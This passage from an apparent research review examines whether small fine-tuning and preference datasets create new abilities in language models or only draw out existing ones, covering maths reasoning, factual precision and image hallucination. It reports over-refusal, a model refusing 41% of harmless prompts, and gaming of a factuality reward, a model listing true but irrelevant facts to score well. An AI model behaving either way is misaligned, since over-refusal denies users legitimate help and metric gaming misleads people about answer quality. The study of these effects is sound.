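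"A thousand examples" also makes the data sound smaller than it is. LIMO's solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so the dataset could contain up to 13 million tokens, and the model went through it 15 times during training. The hypothetical set of 5,000 preference pairs from earlier had only 3 million tokens. A small preference dataset of short chat answers cannot contain this much worked reasoning.

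Muennighoff and colleagues believe that the ability to reason was already in the model and that their training "just activates it". Their evidence can't settle this. They had the starting model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, and this still scored below s1. But a vote can fail even when the model is able to solve the problem. If 10 of the 64 answers are correct and 20 make the same mistake, the vote selects the mistake. Pass@k would count that problem as solved because at least one answer is correct.

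### Training on a single problem

The evidence for elicitation is stronger when the training data contains almost no information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on one maths problem. The problem asks for the wind speed, given the pressure on a sail, and takes a little algebra and a cube root. The answer in the dataset, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7.

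The main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could almost solve this problem before training. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. At each training step, the model wrote 1,024 answers, and the algorithm made the rewarded ones more likely. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, almost as high as the 75.2% reached with 1,209 problems.

The model was nearly always right on the training problem before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand further steps. By step 1,860, its answers to the training problem were multilingual gibberish that still contained the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it got 74% of MATH-500 right.

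Training on one problem about wind raised a model's scores in every branch of maths on the test, even though the problem can't teach geometry or probability. By then the model had written about 1.9 million answers to that problem, so it had a lot of practice despite the tiny dataset.

The effect varied a lot between models. The table shows average scores over six maths tests:

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
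|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The biggest gains came in Qwen models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Llama gained only 1.5 points from training on one problem, but it gained little from 1,209 problems either. The Qwen "Instruct" model also barely improved, so the important difference may be whether a model has already learned to answer questions properly, rather than whether it is Qwen or Llama.

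*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem designed to combine several subjects improved it more.

### Wrong rewards and no reward

If a single problem can double a model's score, perhaps the reward isn't doing much of the work. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the "correct" answer to the wind problem. They also ran a version with no reward, keeping only an extra term in the loss that encourages the model to vary its output. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

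| Training on the wind problem | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Reward for 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Reward for 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| Reward for 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| Reward for 929725 (an absurd answer) | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| No reward, only the term for variety | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The MATH-500 score rose by 27 points without any reward, about 70% of the improvement from training with the correct answer. The model received no information about which answers were right, so it can't have learned maths from the feedback. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also showed similar improvements without a reward.

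Much of this gain probably came from repairing broken output. Before training, the model's response to one MATH-500 problem repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues found that, for many of the single problems, fixing the format explains much of the gain from training on that problem alone. It explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set. They also found that training on the wind problem brought a clear improvement beyond format.

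The AIME column supports that last point, since the model gained only about two points there without a reward, compared with almost 11 when it was rewarded for answering 12.8. AIME's harder problems need more than a readable final answer, and the correct reward accounted for most of the gain on them. On MATH-500, rewarding the wrong answer 4 was worse than giving no reward, but the model still finished 21 points above where it started.

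All the scores in this table are somewhat too high, because the team saved the model every 20 steps and reported the best result on each test. This would inflate the gain in every row, including the rows with wrong rewards.

These experiments suggest caution in interpreting results from preference pairs. If a Qwen base model gains 25 points on MATH-500 after training on a few thousand pairs, the gain may have nothing to do with the preferences. A control run with random labels would show how much of the gain comes from almost any training.

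### Do trained models solve new problems?

To test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. They covered several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better on the first try. But the researchers concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models, and that the base models could solve some problems the trained ones no longer could.

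Training can raise a model's first-try accuracy while making it less likely to solve some problems over many tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of tries and problem B in 2%. Training then makes the approach that works on A much more common, so the model solves A 90% of the time and B only once in 10,000 tries. Its average first-try accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would have only about a 2.5% chance of solving B.

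The strongest opposing result here is from June 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in three stages:

1. Use pass@k to find the problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model can solve.
2. Give the model guidance from a teacher on those problems.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable.

This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Reinforcement learning can therefore be part of a process that widens the range of problems a model solves.

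This result contradicts Yue and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the model was not finding by itself, and reinforcement learning then consolidated it. The result is better evidence about the effect of adding new information than about the effect of rewards alone. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems if given thousands of tries.

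If a model writes both answers in a preference pair and a program marks the correct one, the pairs mostly select among things the model can already do. Step-DPO's pairs are useful partly because they select single steps instead of whole answers. If a stronger model writes the chosen answers, the pairs can bring in reasoning from outside, as the teacher does in the curriculum method.

### Elicitation as reweighting

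Li and Liu build a general account on this distinction. They limit elicitation to answers within a model's practical reach and define capability creation as enlarging that set of answers. Whether the training uses demonstrations or rewards doesn't determine which one occurs.

Their argument starts from the goal that many kinds of reinforcement learning and preference training share:

$$\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

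Here $q$ is the new model, $p_0$ is the reference model and $R$ is the reward. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Li and Liu call this a free-energy view because a formula in physics has the same form. That formula describes a system that settles into low-energy states while random motion keeps it spread out, and high reward corresponds to low energy.

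The ideal solution is the same reweighted reference model that DPO's loss comes from. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, it satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the correct answer has a reward 1 higher than every other answer, and β is 0.1. In DPO's theory, an advantage of 1 means that the labels favour the correct answer 73% of the time. The results are:

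| Chance of the correct answer before training | Chance of at least one success in 64 tries | Ideal chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | less than 0.00001% | 0.002% |

The reference penalty favours elicitation, because the same reward that makes a 1-in-100 answer almost certain leaves a 1-in-a-billion answer practically impossible. This limit loosens as the labels favour the correct answer more consistently. If they favoured it every time, the implied advantage would be infinite and, in theory, the penalty would no longer constrain the model.

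Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model writes, and this limit, along with the penalty, keeps the model close to its starting point. A model that never writes the correct answer never gets the reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 71.4% on MATH-500 without the penalty and 70.8% with it, though their penalty was very weak.

In SFT, by contrast, the loss for a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so training pushes harder on solutions to which the model assigns a low probability. This is why 800 solutions from a stronger model could, in principle, teach LIMO something new, while rewarding the model's own attempts could not. DPO can also include answers the model would never write, but it learns from a comparison and keeps the reference model in its loss.

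### How many tries count as "can"?

The second row of the table shows a weakness in the definition, which is that the result depends on how many tries a researcher allows. The jump to 69% looks like a new capability to a researcher who stops at 64 tries, but it looks like elicitation to one who allows 10,000, because that many tries would turn up the answer 63% of the time.

Li and Liu accept this. What a model can reach depends, in their account, on the sampling method, the way of checking answers and the computing budget as well as on the model. They separate four situations:

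- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more consistent.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up with enough samples, and training makes it common.
- The model would have to get through a long chain of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling rarely arrives at the end. Search, tools or feedback on individual steps can help it across.
- The behaviour is out of reach altogether until the model gets new information or a different kind of training.

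Wang and colleagues' single problem fits the first two situations, and the curriculum method looks more like the third. LIMO is harder to place because Ye and colleagues measured only first-try accuracy. It would help to give the starting model thousands of tries at the AIME problems that only LIMO solved. Someone would also have to check the reasoning, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and lucky guesses would be common over that many tries.

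## Do answers become more factual, or only shorter and more cautious?

A maths answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a biography may contain twenty claims, some true and some false. A model can make its biographies more accurate just by leaving out low-confidence claims. So when a factuality score rises after training, the model may have learned more facts, it may more reliably output facts it had already learned, or it may just make fewer claims.

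The most relevant study is one of the few on a small preference dataset, with 3,700 pairs. The trained model's answers contained more correct claims and a smaller share of false ones, so the improvement didn't come only from leaving claims out. But an LLM judge rated these answers lower than the original model's. Fine-tuning can add new facts, but it does so slowly and can damage the model's existing knowledge.

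### Precision and the number of correct facts

To measure the factuality of a long answer, researchers usually split it into separate claims and check each one. Factual precision is the share of claims that are correct:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{F}{T}$$

Here $F$ is the number of correct claims and $T$ is the total number of claims.

In an invented example, a model writes a biography with 20 claims, of which 14 are correct. After training, it writes one with 10 claims, of which 9 are correct. Precision rises from 70% to 90%, but the reader gets five fewer correct facts along with five fewer errors. That may be a good trade for a medical question, even though the model hasn't learned any new facts.

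If the new biography had 18 correct claims out of 20, the model would be stating four more facts than before. Even this wouldn't prove it had learned them, because the old model might have included them on another try. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, reports that recall is a bigger problem than missing knowledge. Letting the models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly.

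Two equally knowledgeable models can also hallucinate (present something false as fact) at very different rates if one is more cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%. Llama declined to answer in the remaining 31%, and Gemma in less than 3%.

### Early training on factuality preferences

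Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to make models more accurate without human labels. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography. Pairing each person's biographies in every possible way gave 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 in total, slightly more than a small preference dataset. The higher-scoring biography in each pair became the chosen answer.

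They scored the biographies in two ways. The first method checked each claim against Wikipedia. The second needed no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and measured how often the most common answer came up. The table shows averages per biography for two models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model and training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision |
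|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama-1, DPO with Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama-1, DPO with confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Llama-2, DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Llama-2, DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

The two methods reached similar precision in different ways. With Wikipedia scores, both models stated more correct facts and far fewer wrong ones. With confidence scores, both stated fewer correct facts than before, so part of the gain in precision came from saying less.

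Human fact-checkers confirmed the gain for Llama-1 trained on Wikipedia-based scores, measuring its precision at 58% before DPO and 85% after. The style also changed, with GPT-4 rating the trained Llama-1 as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions.

The gains may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that factuality pairs made from biographies improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biographies, but nearly all the preference methods did poorly on other kinds of questions.

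### Training on 3,700 pairs of similar length

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about facts before answering. Another model wrote 7,000 questions that call for factual answers. For 3,000 of them, the team sampled ten answers per question, each with written reasoning, and used the most precise one for SFT. For the other 4,000, they again sampled ten answers per question and built preference pairs.

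They measured precision with VeriScore. It uses a language model to extract the checkable claims from an answer, searches Google for each claim, and uses a language model to check whether the results support it. They measured detail by the number of supported claims.

A more factual answer tends to be shorter, because deleting a false sentence raises precision and removes words. If the chosen answers were usually shorter, DPO could train the model to write short answers and overshoot, as it did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. To prevent this, the team accepted a pair only if the chosen answer's length was within 10% of the rejected answer's. The two precision scores also had to differ by more than 10 percentage points. About 3,700 questions had a suitable pair.

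The team compared the DPO model with one that had the same SFT followed by online training, meaning reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes as it trains. These are averages over six tests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | (50%) |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
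| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Much as in the invented example, SFT raised precision but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. The DPO model then made about eight more supported claims per answer than the SFT model, with precision 12 points higher, and saying less can't explain both gains.

The gain still probably comes from eliciting knowledge the model already had, because the model generated both answers in every pair. Written reasoning may help it recall facts, but the SFT model also reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the extra gain from DPO.

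The evidence has some weaknesses. On two of the six tests, the DPO model made fewer supported claims than the starting model. The team used VeriScore both to help choose the training pairs and to score the results, although with different models for each. No people checked the answers, and a claim may be true even if a search fails to support it.

### Why the judge preferred the less accurate model

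The DPO model was more precise than the starting model on all six tests, but it lost to the starting model on every one when GPT-4o compared their answers. This is the reverse of other experiments, in which models won more comparisons without becoming more accurate.

This may be because a model can raise its factuality score with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early version of the online training, the team asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail but contained almost no information about Wildes.

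The team therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third adds a bonus of $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

In the invented biography example, the precision part is 0.67 for the long answer and 0.82 for the short one. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the largest value in the team's comparison, the detail part adds 0.27 and 0.23, so the short answer still scores higher. $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.37 for the long answer's five extra facts to offset its five extra errors.

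The team trained separate models with different parts of the reward:

| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | (50%) |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

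The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The team read its answers and found that it added general statements that were true but less relevant. So even a rise in both precision and the number of correct facts doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Adding the judge's preference fixed most of the problem. The model trained with it made 23% more supported claims than the starting model and half as many unsupported ones, and the judge slightly preferred its answers. The DPO pairs were selected for precision and length but not relevance, which may be why the DPO model's win rate fell. The comparison between DPO and online training would be fairer if the pairs were also selected for relevance.

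### Can fine-tuning add new facts?

Demonstrations can teach a model about events that happened after its pretraining, but preference pairs made from its own answers can't. Raghavendra and colleagues tested how well demonstrations do this with Facts100, a dataset of 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the Llama-3-8B base model. Each event has two questions. One is about the new fact itself, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus). The other requires a further step, such as naming that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus).

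The team used SFT to train the model on the direct questions, with responses that stated the event and then the answer. They did the same with a copy already trained on multi-hop questions about older facts. They also tried putting the relevant event in the prompt instead of training on it.

| Accuracy on two-step questions | Before the new events | After SFT on the events | With the event in the prompt |
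|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Model with multi-hop practice | 27% | 55% | 71% |

After SFT, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions correctly, and the practised model answered 81%. Those scores mostly show memorisation, because the models had trained on the same questions. The two-step questions were new, so the results on them are better evidence that the models could use what they had learned. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, which contradicts the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

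The SFT results only weakly support Raghavendra and colleagues' conclusion that multi-hop practice helps a model absorb new knowledge. Training on the events added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the practised one, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. Practice made a much clearer difference when the event was in the prompt, which added 22 points for the base model and 44 for the practised one. Practice seems to have helped the model use a fact given in the prompt more than it helped the model memorise one.

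Even after training, the models often got the event itself wrong. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how learning new facts affects a model's knowledge of old ones. They trained Google's PaLM 2-S base model on sets of 6,142 short question-answer pairs, varying the share of facts that the model didn't know.

A fact counted as unknown if the model answered its question wrongly in all 170 attempts, which used ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy on other questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones.

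Up to that point, the unknown facts did little harm. Accuracy dropped when the team kept training for 50 passes, until the model had memorised the whole training set. When that set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

The damage also spread to other kinds of questions. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers its own knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible cause from earlier research: newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

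The Facts100 results are compatible with this experiment because Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model could use the facts it had just been trained on, while Gekhman and colleagues tested a model's accuracy on other facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge it already has. The original model got some facts right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training on such facts gave 69.9% accuracy on similar test questions, compared with 60.1% after training on facts the model already knew well. Both training sets had the same size and format, so the difference is hard to attribute to style.

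These experiments used demonstrations, but preference pairs can cause similar problems. *FLAME* (2024) compared two ways of making pairs for Llama-2-7B. DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by factuality, made its biographies more accurate. In the other version, one model wrote both answers in each pair but could look things up only for the chosen one. The chosen answers were more factual, yet DPO on these pairs made Llama-2-7B hallucinate more than SFT did. A plausible explanation is that it learned to sound as well informed as the chosen answers without learning the facts in them.

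### Learning to say "I don't know"

Instead of teaching a model facts it doesn't know, developers can teach it to admit that it doesn't know them. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set that was half unknown facts, replacing the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the results for every 100 test questions were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
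|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 43% to 62%, but it gave seven fewer correct answers. The invented biography involved a similar tradeoff, but this one is more favorable because the model avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost.

Researchers can check whether a more cautious model has lost knowledge by making it guess. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B online with a reward of 1 for an answer with no detected errors and 0 otherwise. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", it gave 44% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 22% fewer on GPQA. It was about as accurate as before when told to make its best guess, so it had kept its knowledge and become better at judging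 when to answer.

Developers using reinforcement learning can also adjust how cautious a model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including some about items added after the models' training. Larger models answered more accurately, but they were no better at admitting when they didn't know the answer. Some models denied that the item existed. Asked about copper horse armour, one replied that it wasn't a recognised item and would therefore give no protection, which may sound careful but is false.

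Too much caution makes a model less useful, but there is little good evidence on how much caution a small preference dataset can cause. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a model trained on 465 preference pairs refused about 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless ones. The rates hardly changed when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. But these rates are only for the trained model, so they don't show how many of the refusals the 465 pairs caused.

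### Training that makes a model more confident

Ordinary preference pairs can make a model less factual, because people and LLM judges may choose a confident falsehood over a plain correct answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models with DPO on 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for factuality, and the team counted any answer that scored below 5 out of 10 as a hallucination. Hallucination rates rose in five of the seven models, although some increases were small. For Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

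The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers whenever only the chosen one contained a falsehood. They also gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual. With both changes, six of the seven models hallucinated less than before training. Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate fell from 7.2% to 0.8%.

Some of this improvement may come from caution. The team describes the new model's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise, and a hallucination rate doesn't measure how many correct facts the answers contain. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% after training on a quarter of the data (about 11,000 pairs) and 1.2% after training on all of it, so the quarter brought only a little over a third of the full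 reduction.

A model's confidence can also change without its accuracy changing much. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were overconfident after preference training, and that further tuning reduced their overconfidence but left their accuracy largely unchanged.

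*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on the same data, with up to 25,600 pairs for DPO. The SFT version of Qwen3-4B was well calibrated, while DPO made calibration worse. But the pairs were rather artificial. For maths and trivia questions, the rejected answer was an empty string, so those pairs never ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

DPO can improve calibration if the pairs reward it. In *LoVeC* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to state its confidence in each sentence of a long answer. The original model and an SFT version were both severely overconfident, but DPO on pairs that favoured accurate confidence largely corrected this. DPO also worked, though slightly less well, when the model being trained, rather than GPT-4o, labelled the pairs.

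## Do models that read images learn to rely on the image?

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors and feeds them to a language model together with the question. Researchers can therefore delete, crop or replace the image without changing any words in the question or answer. It is harder to delete a fact from a language model's memory to see whether its answer changes.

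This field is also unusually relevant to small preference datasets because teams normally use about 10,000 pairs, and some use fewer than 5,000. The usual goal is to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the picture.

### Training without the pictures

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO uses the images in its training data. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a larger preference dataset about images. They then repeated the training with all the images removed.

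MMHalBench has 96 questions about pictures, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. Both versions received the pictures during this test. The version trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly higher.

A model trained with DPO can ignore the image because both answers in a pair are about the same image. If the chosen answers tend to be more detailed or more careful, the model can learn to favour them from the text alone.

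This result is limited because ordinary DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, which left very little improvement for the images to contribute to. The experiment also tests only what the model learned from the pairs. A model can learn nothing new about using images and still use them when it answers.

### Keeping the answer and changing the image

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a second kind of comparison to DPO. Both sides have the same question and the same answer, but one side has the true image $m$ and the other has a degraded image $m'$, a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The extra loss is

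$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w\mid m)-s(y_w\mid m')\,]\Big),\qquad s(y\mid m)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}$$

As before, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $x$ is the question and $s$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer. Suppose the question is what colour the bus is, and training doubles the probability of "yellow" with both the true image and the crop. The two terms cancel, so the loss doesn't change. If training instead halves the probability with the crop, the loss falls. Length and tone can't lower the loss, because the answer is the same with both images.

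As in ordinary DPO, the gap can also widen while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues therefore added a third term, which penalises the model if the chosen answer's probability falls when the model is given the true image.

With the same 10,000 pairs, mDPO raised Bunny's score to 2.96. Removing the image comparison cut this to 2.36, so most of the gain came from that comparison. The degraded image also had to be fairly similar to the original. Replacing it with an unrelated picture gave 2.81 and far more hallucinated objects on another test, probably because unrelated pictures are too easy to tell apart from the original.

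About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO came from twelve questions that make false assumptions about the picture. The average score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model could do well on them by disputing every question's assumptions, but that wouldn't explain why the score on counting questions also rose, from 2.50 to 3.50.

However, Bunny's object coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4% on AMBER, a test in which models describe 1,004 pictures with known contents. Coverage is the share of the listed objects that a description mentions. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture also fell, from 9.8% to 4.9%. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, but it means some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

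### Long captions with fewer objects

Suppose a photo shows a table, a cup, a cat and a chair. The old model mentions all four and adds a vase that isn't there, so 20% of the objects it mentions are wrong. The new model mentions only the table and the cup, and gets nothing wrong. This is the same tradeoff as in the invented biography, except that the new model can still write ninety words by describing the cup at length, so its caption doesn't look less informative.

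Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found this pattern in four public models, all made by adding preference training to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023. Some of the preference datasets are small. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 6,000 examples for HA-DPO and 16,000 for RLAIF-V. Lee asked each model to describe 500 photos in detail.

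| Model | Wrong object mentions | Coverage | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption | Wrong mentions by starting model at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (starting model) | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | n/a |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 7.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 6.3% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 6.8% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | 10.6% |

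RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer captions than the starting model but mentioned about a third fewer kinds of objects. None of the four models clearly improved its F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage.

In the example of the table and the cup, the starting model could have matched the trained one by stopping after the cup. For the last column, Lee made the starting model stop sooner, without training it, by adding a constant to the score of the token that ends a caption. Lee chose the constant so that coverage matched each trained model's.

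Stopping early reproduced 61% of the reduction in wrong mentions for RLAIF-V, 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 photos, the figures were 58%, 61% and 74%. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V kept an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points, CHAIR-DPO kept 2.4 to 4.6, CSR kept 1.3 to 2.5, and HA-DPO kept no measurable advantage.

Controlling for length would have missed most of this. When Lee instead stopped the starting model at the same number of words, that reproduced at most 24% of the reduction. A length-controlled win rate would also miss it, because two captions of equal length can mention very different numbers of objects.

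The remaining advantage is an estimate relative to one simple alternative, early stopping. Asking the starting model for a brief description gave fewer wrong mentions than early stopping at the same coverage, clearly so on AMBER. A better use of the starting model might therefore shrink the advantage further.

The trained models were similarly cautious when asked yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. RLAIF-V answered "yes" less often than the starting model, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 to 5.6 points. When Lee adjusted the starting model to answer "yes" as often as each trained model, its accuracy was always within 0.8 points of that model's.

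### Putting the missing objects back

Making the models write more brought back few of the missing objects, so preference training had done more than teach them to stop too soon. When Lee lowered the score of the end token to make the captions longer, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2–9% of their lost coverage. At least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. For example, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about the couple enjoying their cake to a wedding caption that already named the people and the cake.

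The starting model's captions of the same photos mentioned nearly half of the objects that the trained models missed. Lee used these captions to repair the trained models' captions. If the starting model had mentioned an object with high confidence and the trained model's caption didn't mention it, Lee added a sentence saying that the object was also in the image. The results below are for the second set of photos and count each kind of object once per caption, which makes error rates higher than in the previous table.

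| Model | Coverage, before → after repair | Wrong objects, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.1% | 26.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% |

With coverage restored, most of the gain disappeared. RLAIF-V was still about five points better than the starting model, but the other two were only one or two points better.

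This repair probably understates what the trained models learned, because more than half of the objects it added weren't in the photos, and those errors came from the starting model. The trained models also mostly left out doubtful objects, although ending a caption early does that to some extent too. On the second set of photos, 73% of all the objects in the starting model's captions were correct, but only 38–42% of the objects that the trained models omitted were correct.

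### Swapping the picture

Lee also tested directly whether the models' new caution depends on the picture. The starting model's captions contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of imagined ones, and Lee measured how much preference training changed the probability of the object's name in each mention. Good training should make the names of imagined objects much less likely and change those of real objects little. Lee then repeated the measurement with a different photo in the prompt. If the model uses the picture, this swap should remove most of the gap between real and imagined objects.

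RLAIF-V passed this test. With the right photo, it cut the probability of a typical imagined object to about a thousandth of its original value, and the probability of a real one to about a fifteenth. The gap between these two reductions was 4.21 on a logarithmic scale, and it shrank to 0.85 with the wrong photo. CHAIR-DPO had a gap of 0.52 with either photo. CSR and HA-DPO had small gaps, which were slightly larger with the wrong photo.

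Those three models had apparently learned which words are risky in a caption, whatever the picture shows. If models often wrongly report a chair next to a table, a model can make fewer mistakes by mentioning chairs less, without using the image any more than before. CHAIR-DPO had an advantage at equal coverage and still failed the swap test, so such an advantage doesn't prove better use of the image.

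All of Lee's results come from one starting model and one prompt, so newer models may behave differently.

### Training on 1,400 to 10,000 examples

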